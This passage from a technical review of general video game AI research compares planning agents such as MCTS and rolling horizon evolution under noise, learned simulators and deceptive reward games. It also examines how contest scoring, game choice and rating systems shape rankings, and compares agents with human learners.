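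The overall win rate also does not show the large differences between games. Only about a dozen of the 62 games distinguished agents with many simulations from those with few. In more than half, the agent rarely won at any budget. In Intersection, it won every time with four or more simulations. Seaquest was one of the few games in which the agent kept improving as its budget increased.

Nelson's figure of 22 percent early losses may make the agent look better than it is. A reviewer of his paper pointed out that staying alive in Pac-Man without eating all the dots takes some skill, but pushing the blocks in Sokoban into a hopeless position and waiting for the clock to run out takes none.

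Rolling horizon evolution gains about as little from extra time. Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, ran it on 20 games, half of them without chance, and played each game 100 times per setting. The table shows win rates for 24 sequences of 20 actions each, with different numbers of calls to the forward model per move, and for the sample open-loop MCTS agent:

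| Agent | Calls per move | All games | Games without chance | Games with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution (random search at this budget) | 480 | 46.6% | 32.9% | 60.3% |
| Evolution | 960 | 47.9% | 34.6% | 61.1% |
| Evolution | 1,440 | 48.1% | 35.4% | 60.7% |
| Evolution | 1,920 | 48.3% | 36.3% | 60.2% |
| Open-loop MCTS | 480 | 41.5% | 22.2% | 60.7% |

Testing 24 sequences of 20 actions uses all 480 calls, so the agent in the first row never evolves anything. It plays the first move of the best random sequence it tried. Quadrupling the budget added less than 2 points, which is within the standard error. Gaina and colleagues concluded that at the contest's budget, the basic method searches no better than random sampling.

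MCTS fell behind only in the deterministic games. In those games, a sequence that succeeds in simulation will succeed again in play, so an agent can rely on a single success, but MCTS averages that success with the failures around it. MCTS also looked only ten steps ahead. With 20 sequences, evolution won 44.8 percent of its games when looking ten steps ahead and 47.5 percent when looking 20 steps ahead, so looking further ahead probably explains only part of evolution's lead.

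Extra time helps some planners, as Geffner and Geffner showed for IW(1). A GVGAI contest with a longer time limit would therefore probably have widened Iterated Width's lead over plain MCTS.

### Noise in the game and in the simulator

GVGAI's planners can rely on their simulator, called the forward model, because it runs the game's own code. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues made it less reliable by replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with different, random ones. They did this in both the game and the forward model, in the game alone, or in the forward model alone. In another test, without this noise, they discounted the scores the forward model returned.

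The six agents were the winners of the 2014 and 2015 contests and two sample agents. Each played Aliens, Butterflies, Sheriff and Seaquest 500 times per condition. These are their average win rates:

| Agent | Normal rules | Noise in both | Noise in the game only | Noise in the model only | Discounted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89% | 50% | 40% | 64% | 81% |
| YBCriber | 89% | 49% | 47% | 77% | 56% |
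| Open-loop MCTS (sample) | 82% | 75% | 69% | 83% | 87% |
| Return42 | 82% | 51% | 34% | 38% | 56% |
| Rolling horizon evolution (sample) | 78% | 54% | 42% | 57% | 81% |
| YOLOBOT | 73% | 54% | 50% | 64% | 64% |

Ranked by contest points, open-loop MCTS tied for fourth under the normal rules and came first in all three noisy conditions. OLETS came first under the normal rules but last when the noise affected both the game and the model.

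If a quarter of the actions go wrong, a plan that needs ten exact moves works about once in 18 attempts (0.75¹⁰). OLETS rates a move by the best continuation it has found, so it will probably overrate moves that pay off only if every later action goes to plan. Ordinary MCTS averages over random continuations. Some of those that start next to a bomb walk into it, so MCTS already gives that square a poor score.

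Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest instead that agents with simple evaluation functions, based only on the score and on winning or losing, cope better with noise. But the sample evolution agent uses the same evaluation function as the sample MCTS agent, and it fell from 78 to 54 percent. It plays the first move of the single sequence that did best, which under noise may just have been lucky. Averaging outcomes, as MCTS does, seems to matter more than the evaluation function, although nobody tested this separately.

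All six agents did worse with noise in the game alone than with noise in both the game and the agent's simulator. An agent whose simulator leaves out the noise expects its plans to work and goes too close to danger. With noise in the simulator alone, the agent is too careful, which didn't hurt MCTS and hurt most of the others less than noise in the game alone did. This is a problem for planners that rely on their own simplified simulators, as StarCraft bots do, if the simplifications make plans look safer than they are.

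The discounting experiment also changed the ranking, though the modification seems much smaller. The forward model multiplied the score of each simulated state by 0.9 for every step into the future. YBCriber's win rate fell from 89 to 56 percent and Return42's from 82 to 56, while both sample agents improved slightly.

The discount applied to the whole score, including points the agent already had, which probably explains the difference. Suppose an agent has 500 points. A position one step ahead with no new points is worth 450, while a position five steps ahead, after shooting a fish for 1 point, is worth 501 × 0.59, or about 296. An agent that compares positions at different depths, as a search like YBCriber's does, will therefore rate shooting the fish as the worse option. The sample MCTS agent compares positions ten steps ahead and the sample evolution agent compares positions seven steps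 ahead, so the discount shrinks all of each agent's scores equally and barely changes their order.

Subtracting a point for every action had less effect. The main loser was Return42, which fell to 71 percent.

The four games all involve chance and give frequent small rewards, and the researchers chose them partly because good agents win them often, so the results may not carry over to puzzles. Nobody retuned the agents for the new conditions, so the experiment shows how fragile the 2014 and 2015 winners were as written. A few days' work might have recovered much of the loss.

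### Simulators learned from play

A planner that has to learn its own simulator faces a similar problem, since its predictions will sometimes be wrong. *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (Dockhorn and Lucas) describes an agent for the 2020 learning track, where agents see only a screenshot and the score. The agent learns a local forward model, which predicts each square of the board separately from the squares around it.

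1. The agent cuts the screenshot into square tiles and gives each distinct picture a number, so the screen becomes a small grid of numbers.
2. For every square and every step of play, it records the square's content, its neighbours in a cross shape, the action taken, and what the square contained afterwards.
3. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the last item from the others.
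4. It trains a second model to predict the reward from the number of tiles of each type before and after the step.
5. It searches ahead with these two models as it would with a real simulator.

For example, if the player is just left of an empty square and presses Right, the player will be in that square at the next step. The rule is the same everywhere on the board, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it for each position. A board of 100 squares gives 100 training examples per step, which helps when there are only two practice levels. The researchers also rotated and mirrored those levels to get more levels, and steered the agent towards situations it hadn't yet seen.

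The learned-model agent's results were compared with published scores for planners that used the true forward model. In Labyrinth, a maze without chance, the learned-model agent won every run on all five levels, although it had been trained on only two of them. No agent with the true model won more than 20 percent of its runs on any level. In Water Puzzle, another maze, the learned-model agent scored the maximum of 15 points on both levels, while MCTS with the true model averaged 8.5 and 6.8.

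A learned model can't be more accurate than the game's own code, so the advantage must come from the search. Dockhorn and Lucas used a breadth-first search that continues from one move to the next until it finds a way out, whereas the standard planners start again at each move or look only a few steps ahead. The results show that the learned model was accurate enough for mazes, but not how much an agent loses by using one instead of the game's code. Dockhorn and Lucas left the test that would measure this, running the same search with both models, for future work.

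In Boulderdash, Zelda and Sokoban, the scores with learned and true models were also similar, but mostly because nearly every agent failed. Random moves did about as well. The clearest loss was in Gold Digger, where the agent averaged 7.5 and 4.4 points on the two levels, while MCTS with the true model averaged 154 and 67.4.

One cause is that the model predicts each square on its own. Suppose an enemy moves to one of four neighbouring squares with equal probability. The model gives each square a 25 percent chance of containing the enemy and draws each result separately. The enemy therefore vanishes in 32 percent of simulated steps, appears once in 42 percent, and appears two or more times in 26 percent. The reward model also failed to learn that collecting gold is worthwhile, so the agent would have had little reason to go after it even if random enemies had been simulated correctly.

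### Games with misleading rewards

A planner with a perfect simulator can still go wrong if it follows the score. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, wrote GVGAI games in which the easy points lead away from the best result, and tested 36 agents, most of them from the contests. Each agent played each level ten times, for 360 runs per level. The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent took the better option:

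| Level | Tempting option | Better option | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | A path with coins close by | A path with more coins further on | 116 |
| Flower | Picking a flower at once | Letting it grow, up to a value of 10 points | 133 |
| SisterSaviour | Killing three hostages for 2 points each | Rescuing them for 1 point each, which lets the player beat an enemy worth 14 | 14 |
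| DeceptiZelda 1 | A safe exit nearby | An exit past dangerous spiders, worth 10 points | 4 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | Eating a tenth piece of cheese, which is fatal | Stopping at nine pieces | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | Leaving by the exit early | Eating nine pieces and then leaving | 48 |

Anderson and colleagues trace these failures to three shortcuts. Some agents look only a short way ahead and take the nearest points. Others rely on good plans resembling one another, so they neglect the dangerous corridor in DeceptiZelda, where most routes end in death and only a few reach the better exit. Others learn a general rule, such as "cheese is good", and apply it where it no longer holds. In WaferThinMints 1, most planners avoided the harmful tenth piece of cheese because they simulate each situation afresh, but three otherwise decent agents failed completely, probably because they generalise from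 earlier contacts with objects.

Some of these choices aren't mistakes under GVGAI's rules, which put wins before score. An agent that leaves WaferThinMints 2 early has won the game, and taking the safe exit in DeceptiZelda is a sensible way to avoid losing. SisterSaviour is a fairer test because an agent that kills the hostages can no longer beat the enemies and loses. Only 14 of the 360 SisterSaviour runs found the better option.

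The agents ranked differently on these games than in the contests. IceLab, which had never finished above tenth in a contest, came first. Return42 came second, YOLOBOT fourth, YBCriber eighth and MaastCTS2 fifteenth. Anderson and colleagues see this as support for their argument that sophisticated agents rely on assumptions about typical games and are easier to trick. This evidence is weak, since several contest winners still finished in the top ten of 36, and the simplest search methods took most of the bottom places.

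They also suggest that someone could design a game to defeat any particular agent. That seems plausible for planners with 40 milliseconds per move, so a contest's choice of games can determine which weaknesses matter. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) extends the idea to deep reinforcement learning agents, which have no forward model. Its four types of deception include delayed rewards and rules that hold only at first.

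### Improving MCTS one part at a time

MaastCTS2's additions together raised the win rate of basic MCTS by 17 points over 60 games, from 31.0 to 48.4 percent. Soemers and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The starting point in this table is basic MCTS with the safety check, which drops the actions that most often lose at once:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| MCTS with the safety check | 30.0% |
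| Plus discarding tree nodes that show nothing new | 33.0% |
| Plus favouring actions that did well before | 33.2% |
| Plus loss avoidance | 33.3% |
| Plus learned weights for object types | 36.1% |
| All additions, but without a test for chance | 41.6% |
| All additions | 48.4% |

The margins of error are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the four separate additions all helped, but the weaker three are too close to rank. The safety check by itself didn't add any wins, but it reduced the share of losses that came before the time limit, from 56.7 to 51.0 percent. Nelson found the same pattern with extra time, in which an agent survives longer without getting closer to the goal.

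Learned weights probably helped most because they reward the agent for moving towards useful objects, even ones more than ten steps away. They raised the win rate from 33 to 52 percent on one set of ten games but made no significant difference on the puzzle set. Loss avoidance helped on two of the six sets and hardly at all on the others.

The test for chance did not help on its own but added almost 7 points to the full agent. At the start of a game, the agent plays five random sequences of five actions, three times each, in the forward model. If any sequence gives different results, or the game has moving characters, the agent treats the game as random. Otherwise it values each move at three quarters of its average plus one quarter of the best result found below it in the search tree, instead of the plain average. A move with an average of 0.3 and a best result of 1.0 counts as 0.475. The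 extra weight on the best result makes sense because the agent can count on repeating it.

Some improvements came from settings that contestants might overlook. Soemers's basic version won 31.0 percent of its games, compared with 26.5 percent for the sample open-loop agent. His version explores less, starts searching in the 1 second before the game, and simulates up to ten moves beyond the tree instead of ten from the current position. Two entries described as MCTS can therefore differ by several percentage points in win rate even if neither adds anything new.

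GVGAI's slow engine also affects which improvements help most. Soemers and colleagues point out that a slow forward model hurts a planner that explores many states more than one that spends extra time analysing the states it already has. Path-finding to a distant coin might take too long to be worthwhile in a game with a very fast simulator, because the agent could run hundreds of extra simulations in the same time, but in GVGAI it was the biggest single improvement listed.

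### Which games suit MCTS

GVGAI's games differ in many ways at once, so researchers have also built games in which they can adjust one property at a time. Finnsson and Björnsson, in *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, started with a race in which each player moves a runner along parallel lanes. One lane is safe, the others add penalty points, and the runner with the fewest points wins. They varied the race's length and number of lanes and had MCTS play against a perfect opponent.

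Adding lanes gives MCTS more moves to search, but the effect on its performance depended on the penalties. When every wrong step lost 1 point, extra lanes hardly mattered. When lanes further from the safe one carried larger penalties, extra lanes made MCTS perform much worse. When the penalties also grew along the lane, longer races made it perform worse as well. The size of the game tree is therefore a poor guide to how MCTS will perform unless the penalties for mistakes are also known.

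A second experiment varied the share of simulations that ended with a winner. Each player had ten runners, but some couldn't move, and the game was a draw if nobody finished within a set number of moves. MCTS improved quickly as the share of simulations with a winner rose, and was close to its best at about 30 percent. Ten-step rollouts in GVGAI will often reach no ending, so the sample agent depends on the score to tell positions apart.

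The third experiment tested moves that look excellent because only one reply defeats them. If only one of the opponent's 20 possible replies refutes a move, a random opponent will miss it 95 percent of the time, so MCTS at first rates the move as nearly winning. In a pawn game with such a trap, MCTS found the right move within 500,000 steps of search when each side had one pawn in the middle of the board. With two pawns it needed up to 2.5 million steps, and with four up to 25 million. With six pawns it still hadn't found the right move after 50 million steps.

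Many one-player GVGAI games, such as Frogs, cause the opposite error by making safe moves look deadly. Loss avoidance works there because the player can choose to step aside. Soemers doubts that loss avoidance would work against an opponent, since a move with many losing continuations may then really be dangerous.

A much larger study suggests that such findings are hard to turn into predictions. In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) ran 60 versions of MCTS and a random player on 1,494 games, mostly board games, in 268,386 plays. They described each game by 809 features, such as whether it involves chance or uses a chessboard, and trained a model to predict which of two MCTS versions would win.

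On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the model's predictions for games it hadn't seen were off by 0.43 on average. Always guessing the average result was off by 0.59, so the features helped, but the model was still far from reliable. The most useful feature was how often the first player wins when both play at random, which doesn't distinguish between versions of MCTS. The second was whether rollouts stop after zero or four moves, which predicted poor results in general, as expected for agents that couldn't evaluate an unfinished position. Short rollouts are more useful in GVGAI than in board games because agents can use the running score, except when the score doesn't change.

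MCTS is less appealing when an agent has a good way to evaluate positions. In *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) tested search methods on eight games of chance, including backgammon, with 10 seconds per move and 30 trained evaluation functions per game. Each method played 14,400 matches against the same opponent, a standard search that computes expected values. Their new method did better on average than the main existing ones, including three forms of MCTS that used the trained evaluations.

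The new method always follows the line of play that looks best so far, samples one outcome at each chance event, and then updates the values with the game's exact probabilities. Suppose a move wins only if a die shows six. If three of the first ten simulated rolls are sixes, MCTS values the move at about 0.3, whereas the new method weights the winning outcome by 1/6 from the start.

The method couldn't have entered GVGAI in this form, because the forward model doesn't give probabilities and entrants can't train an evaluation function for a game they haven't seen. With only samples and 40 milliseconds per move, averaging over simulations is reasonable, and the noise experiments suggest it is fairly safe.

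## How scoring and the choice of games shape the ranking

Adding noise to GVGAI's games changed the ranking of the 2014 and 2015 winners. Combining the results differently, choosing different games or including one more entrant can also change a ranking, even if every agent plays exactly as before.

### GVGAI's points

In each game, GVGAI's organisers rank the agents by win rate. They break ties by average score, then by how quickly the agents finished. The top ten agents get 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, a scale borrowed from Formula 1, and the rest get nothing. The agent with the most points over all the games wins. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues explain that the scale rewards agents that do well across different games, so a huge lead in one game can't decide the contest.

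Their robustness study first ranked six agents by these rules on four unmodified games. The table shows each agent's points:

| Agent | Average win rate | Aliens | Butterflies | Sheriff | Seaquest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89.00% | 10 | 25 | 18 | 15 | 68 |
| YBCriber | 89.35% | 18 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 66 |
| Return42 | 81.55% | 8 | 18 | 8 | 25 | 59 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.70% | 25 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 57 |
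| Open-loop MCTS | 82.45% | 12 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 57 |
| Rolling horizon evolution | 78.10% | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |

YBCriber had the highest average win rate but came second to OLETS. Its lead over OLETS in wins is well within the margin of error, so the difference in order means little. The tie between open-loop MCTS and YOLOBOT on 57 points is harder to defend, because open-loop MCTS won 195 more of its 2,000 games than YOLOBOT did.

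YOLOBOT and open-loop MCTS tie because points depend on an agent's place in each game, regardless of margin. In Aliens, three agents won all 500 of their games, and YOLOBOT got 25 points for having the highest average score. Open-loop MCTS lost four of its 500 games and got 12 points. In Seaquest, open-loop MCTS won 46.6 percent of its games and got 12 points, while YOLOBOT won one game in 500, came last of six and still got 8. The tie-break rule compares first places, then second places and so on, but it doesn't separate the two agents because each had one first place, two fourth places and one sixth.

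Ranking agents by average win rate is also biased toward games where their win rates differ most. The six agents' win rates range from 97.4 to 100 percent in Aliens and from 0.2 to 69.8 percent in Seaquest, so the ranking would depend heavily on Seaquest and hardly at all on Aliens.

The choice of games matters as much as the scoring formula. OLETS wins only if the set includes both Butterflies and Sheriff. Without Butterflies, YBCriber would have won with 51 points. Without Sheriff, YBCriber and Return42 would have tied on 51, and Return42 would have won the tie-break because it came first in Seaquest. A real contest uses ten games, so each game has less influence, but ToVo2's fall from first to eighth between two rounds in 2016 suggests that ten games are still too few for a stable ranking.

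### One more entrant

Another odd effect of awarding points by place is that removing one agent can change the order of the others. If YBCriber were removed from the same table, every agent that finished below it in a game would move up one place there. OLETS would have 73 points, YOLOBOT and open-loop MCTS 65 each, Return42 63 and rolling horizon evolution 54. Return42 would then be fourth, behind YOLOBOT and open-loop MCTS, although it finished ahead of both in the actual ranking.

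YBCriber's entry lowered the scores of YOLOBOT and open-loop MCTS by 8 points each, because it pushed each of them down a place in three games. Return42 lost only 4 points, because it beat YBCriber in Butterflies and Seaquest and was already last in the other two games, where a place is worth 2 points. These are one-player games, so YBCriber's entry didn't affect how the others played. Elections that give points for each place on a voter's list have the same weakness, because an extra candidate can reverse the order of two others.

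An agent's average win rate doesn't depend on the other entrants in one-player games, but it does in head-to-head contests, where the other entrants are its opponents.

### Rings of wins

The StarCraft contests at AIIDE rank bots by their share of wins in a full round robin, which works best if a bot that beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. Slides from AIIDE (2019) explain why this can fail, using three strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A rush, or very early attack, beats a player who spends early money on a second base. That player beats one who spends the money on defences, because the extra income pays for a larger army later. The defensive player beats the rush.

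*2017 Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) reports that the top ten bots formed a cycle in which each beat the next: ZZZKBot (1st), PurpleWave (2nd), Steamhammer (10th), CherryPi (6th), Iron (3rd), Microwave (5th), Arrakhammer (8th), Tyr (9th), cpac (4th) and McRave (7th), which beat ZZZKBot.

A ring can form even when the ranking is almost perfectly consistent. If ten bots each beat everyone ranked below them, a single upset in which the last bot beat the first would create one. In the 2017 ring, the bot with the better final rank won six of the ten pairings, and the other four were upsets. Some of these results could also be due to luck, since each pair played 110 games and two equally strong bots would typically finish about eight games apart by chance alone. The slides for 2019 report no real ring, but McRave's win over the champion shows that a bot can finish first in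 a round robin without beating every opponent.

When strategies beat each other in a ring, the result also depends on the mix of entrants. Suppose a rusher beats an expander (which builds a second base early), the expander beats a defender, and the defender beats the rusher, each in 70 percent of their games. All three average 50 percent. If someone enters a copy of the rusher, the defender's average rises to 57 percent, the expander's falls to 43, and the defender wins the tournament. Copies are a practical concern in StarCraft, where there have been many altered versions of the bot Locutus.

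BananaBrain finished so narrowly ahead of Stardust in the 2023 contest that a different set of entrants could have reversed their order. By the head-to-head table in *AIIDE 2023*, Stardust would have finished about half a point ahead if UAlbertaBot and Steamhammer had not entered and the other results had stayed the same. BananaBrain gained most on Stardust against those two opponents.

### Why Planet Wars dropped its rating system

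The organisers of the 2025 Planet Wars contest at the IEEE Conference on Games planned to use TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players on its Xbox consoles. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. After every game, it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. The changes are larger if the result was a surprise or the estimates were uncertain. It doesn't need every pair to play equally often, so it suits a league with many entrants.

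A rating system such as Elo assumes that one number can describe a player's skill. If a rusher beats an expander, the expander beats a defender, and the defender beats the rusher, no three ratings can fit the results, because each player would have to be rated above the one it beats. The ratings in such a group depend on who has played whom recently.

According to planet-wars-rts, the league's results were unstable and often disagreed with the head-to-head results and the average win rates. The organisers don't name a cause, but possible causes include rings, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the presence of several versions of the same agents in the league. The organisers instead ranked the entrants by average win rate and checked the order against the head-to-head results. In planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results* (2025), the Frankfurt team's TeamTitansV3 is first and NanaBoshi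 second.

Average win rates also depend on which opponents an agent plays and how often. One agent in planet-wars-rts' *league matchups* won 21.0 percent of its 5,500 games, but its average rises to 24.4 percent if every opponent counts equally, because it played some opponents more often than others. It lost all 700 of its games against four versions of NanaBoshi and all 580 against three versions of the TeamTitans agent, so both averages may count the same weakness several times.

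Any sensible scoring formula would pick the same winner when one agent is as far ahead as the Frankfurt agent was in the full-observation league at GECCO. But in planet-wars-rts' *GECCO 2025 Results* (2025), the agents in second to sixth place range from 62.7 to 55.4 percent, and a different formula or mix of opponents could easily reorder them.

### Games that tell agents apart

Organisers who can use only ten games in a contest want each one to reveal something about the agents. Nelson varied the number of simulations and found that many games do not.

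In *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018) ran 27 agents on 108 games, almost four million playthroughs in all. They measured how well someone could identify an agent from only its average result in a game.

The answer is measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so identifying one of 27 agents takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

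1. It takes each agent's average result and how much that result varies between playthroughs.
2. For every pair of agents, it calculates how likely the second agent would be to produce the first one's average, assuming a bell curve.
3. It turns these likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1 for each observed result.
4. It subtracts the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the agents, from the original 4.75 bits.

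Suppose only two agents are being compared, and each agent's results vary by about 0.1. If they average 0.49 and 0.50, the game gives almost no information about which agent is playing, since either could easily have produced either result. If they average 0.1 and 0.9, the game gives 0.996 of the one bit needed to tell them apart.

Freeway gave the most information of any single game, 1.89 bits from wins and scores together. The researchers then kept adding the game that contributed most beyond those already chosen. Invest brought the total to 3.08 bits, and two more games brought it to 4.23. With ten games, the total was only 4.68. Intersection gave the third most information on its own but was never chosen, probably because it is so similar to Freeway that it separates the same agents.

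Invest ranks near the top even though no agent ever wins it. All of its information comes from the scores, which vary widely. Under GVGAI's rules, the agents would all tie on wins, and the one with the highest score would get the 25 points.

A set of games that identifies agents well does not necessarily rank them well. Stephenson and colleagues found games in which agents that do well on most other games do badly. They warn that whoever selects the games can control which agents perform best, and that the collection may favour one approach, since nobody knows whether it represents all possible games. The top ten also depends on the 27 agents. A game that they all lose with the same score gives no information now, but it could become useful when a better agent arrives.

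### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of students and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied it to agents and games. In their model, the probability that an agent succeeds at a game is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

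where θ is the agent's ability. The game's difficulty *b* is the ability at which an agent has an even chance of success. Its discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point.

On a game of difficulty 0 with a discrimination of 2, a strong agent of ability 1 succeeds 88 percent of the time and a weak agent of ability −1 succeeds 12 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, the rates are 55 and 45 percent, so the game barely separates the two agents. With a discrimination of −0.5, the rates are 38 and 62 percent, so the weak agent succeeds more often. Ability, difficulty and discrimination are not known in advance, so the software starts with rough ability estimates, uses them to estimate each game's difficulty and discrimination, updates the ability estimates from those, and repeats.

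The Atari data came from published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 games, and success meant reaching the human score. The GVGAI data came from 23 agents in the 2015 contest, and success meant winning at least as often as losing. Discrimination was positive, meaning that agents that were better overall were more likely to succeed, for 37 of the 41 Atari games that the researchers could analyse and for 148 of 154 GVGAI levels.

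Atari Tennis is one of the exceptions, with the highest difficulty and a discrimination of −0.13. This is probably because an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so a weak agent that does nothing useful may outscore a stronger one that tries to play.

The other eight Atari games had to be left out because every method got the same result. Every method beat the human score in Krull, and none did in the other seven, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agents as strong as Agent57 would all beat the human score in every game, so this measure could not be used to distinguish them.

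The researchers' estimates of ability ranked the agents in almost the same order as their average scores did, so the method wouldn't have changed who won. It is more informative about a separate property, which they call generality. An agent that wins only the five easiest of ten games seems to have a limit on the difficulty it can handle, while one that wins five games scattered from easy to hard seems to be a specialist. To measure generality, the researchers group the games by difficulty, calculate the variance of an agent's results within each group, and take the inverse of the sum. An agent that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it has no variance within the groups and gets the highest possible value.

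Among the GVGAI agents, ability and generality were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo find this reassuring because it suggests that agents hadn't improved by specialising. The evidence is thin, though. There were 23 agents, and difficulty was derived from their own results, so a puzzle counts as hard if these planners failed at it.

The researchers advise organisers to check why a game has low or negative discrimination before removing it to get a cleaner ranking. The game may be faulty or depend too much on luck. But it may also expose a weakness that most strong agents share, as the games with misleading rewards were designed to do, and removing it would make those agents look more general than they are.

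### Finding the best agent with few trials

Most trials in a large comparison only confirm what a few trials have shown. In the data from the 2018 information-gain study, most agents either nearly always win a given game or nearly always lose it. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, used this pattern to find the best agent for each game with far fewer trials. They treated each game as a row of slot machines, one per agent, and each trial as one pull.

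The Regret Change Potential method keeps a range of plausible win rates for each agent in each game, and the range narrows as trials accumulate. For the agent that currently leads a game, the method calculates how far the true win rate could plausibly lie below the observed one. For every other agent, it calculates how far the top of that agent's range lies above the leader's observed win rate. The next trial goes to the agent and game with the largest difference.

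Suppose agent A has won 9 of 10 trials in one game and agent B has won 8 of 10. In another game, agent C has won all 10 and agent D none. A's true win rate could plausibly be as low as 0.60, which is 0.30 below its observed rate. B's could be as high as 0.94, which is 0.04 above A's observed rate. The corresponding figure for C is 0.28, and D's is negative because even its highest plausible win rate is below C's observed rate. The next trial goes to A, which has the largest figure, and D gets no more trials while the other figures remain higher.

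The researchers simulated this by drawing results from the 2018 data, with a budget of 50,000 trials after one initial trial for each agent in each game. They measured regret, the average win rate lost by using the method's pick for each game instead of the true best agent. Averaged over the whole run, regret was 64.5 percent lower than with equal numbers of trials for every agent, and 35.7 percent lower than with the best earlier method, a relative of UCB1. On 1,085 board and puzzle games, the reductions were 55.7 and 35.5 percent.

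The gain was smaller for identifying the single best agent, where the method made 10.4 percent fewer errors than its closest rival on the GVGAI data. The method uses few trials to separate two agents that both win nearly always, because choosing the wrong one barely lowers the win rate. This makes it useful for building an agent like YOLOBOT, which has to pick a search method to suit the game. A contest has to rank every entrant, though, and the unequal numbers of trials would leave the weaker ones with very uncertain results.

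### Whether one agent can be best at all games

These studies compare agents on particular collections of games. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out any broader claim. In the setting Toussaint (2024) describes in *No Free Lunch*, a function assigns a value to each option in a finite set, and an algorithm tries the options one at a time without repeating any. By the theorem, if all possible functions are equally likely, every such algorithm performs equally well on average.

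For example, three closed boxes that may each hold a prize have eight possible arrangements. Whatever order an algorithm opens them in, it finds its first prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the boxes are empty. Choosing the next box based on what the previous ones contained doesn't help, because finding one box empty gives no information about the others.

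If every way of assigning wins to a game's possible move sequences were equally likely, Monte Carlo tree search would do no better than trying sequences at random, and a contest ranking would reflect only the organisers' choice of games.

Ashlock, Pérez-Liébana and Saunders (2017) argue in *General video game playing escapes the no free lunch theorem* that the theorem doesn't apply to video games. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo agree, citing that paper for the observation that some agents are better than others overall on a real benchmark. They add that the theorem's assumption fails once very difficult problems are less likely than easy ones.

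The argument holds, as the boxes show. Suppose the middle box holds a prize whenever any box does. Five arrangements remain, and opening the middle box first finds a prize immediately in four of them, while opening the left box first does so in only two. Later work on the theorem showed that, when the problems in a collection are equally likely, it holds only if the collection includes every shuffled version of each problem. These five arrangements don't meet that condition, because shuffling the one with a single prize in the middle can put that prize on the left, which gives an arrangement outside the collection.

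GVGAI's games fail the same condition. In Aliens, moving Left one step later usually makes little difference to the result, and a bomb that kills the player on one square also kills on the next. A shuffled version of Aliens would have the same number of winning action sequences, but they would be scattered among the losing ones without a pattern. Nobody designs such games, and the short rules of a VGDL file couldn't describe most of them. Search methods work because similar plans tend to have similar results, so one agent can be better than another across all the games that people would plausibly write.

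Where the theorem doesn't apply, a best general agent can exist, but to identify it an organiser would have to decide how likely each kind of game is. A collection with more puzzles would favour different agents from one with more shooting games. Nobody has an agreed way to set these likelihoods, and in the four-game table above, leaving out one game changed the winner.

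## People and language models on games of these kinds

Most contest rankings compare programs with other programs, so even the best general agent in a collection of games may be a poor player by human standards. Human players have no simulator and often no instructions, so they learn a game's rules by playing it, which GVGAI's planners never had to do. Researchers have since asked language models to learn games this way, to play from written rules, and to write programs that play.

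### How quickly people learn an unfamiliar game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues had 300 people play 90 GVGAI-style games. They took 17 games from the GVGAI collection, wrote ten more, and made the rest by changing the objects, movements or winning conditions of those 27. Each person played six games, so each game had 20 players.

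The researchers told players only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar and should try to work out each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so nobody could recognise a key by its picture and guess that it opened a door. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

To compare learners, Tsividis and colleagues multiply the share of levels a player completes by the number of levels completed per step. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. DDQN, a widely used version of deep Q-learning, took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and failed to finish the other three within a million steps. Even if only the first 250,000 steps are counted, DDQN scores 0.4 ×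 2/250,000, about 1/1,600 of that player's score.

DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. A large gap was to be expected, because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, and DDQN still acts mostly at random at that point.

### EMPA, an agent that learns the rules

The researchers also built an agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), to learn more like people do. It assumes the game is written in a simplified version of VGDL, GVGAI's description language, and tries to work out the game's description from what it sees.

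Suppose a red block has moved one square to the right three times in a row. If the block is a missile flying right, this was certain to happen. If it moves at random, with equal chances of staying put or stepping in each of four directions, the probability was 1 in 125. EMPA starts by giving the two explanations equal probability, so it now rates the missile as 125 times as likely. It also treats the effect of a collision between the same two kinds of object as fixed, so it can often learn a rule from a single collision.

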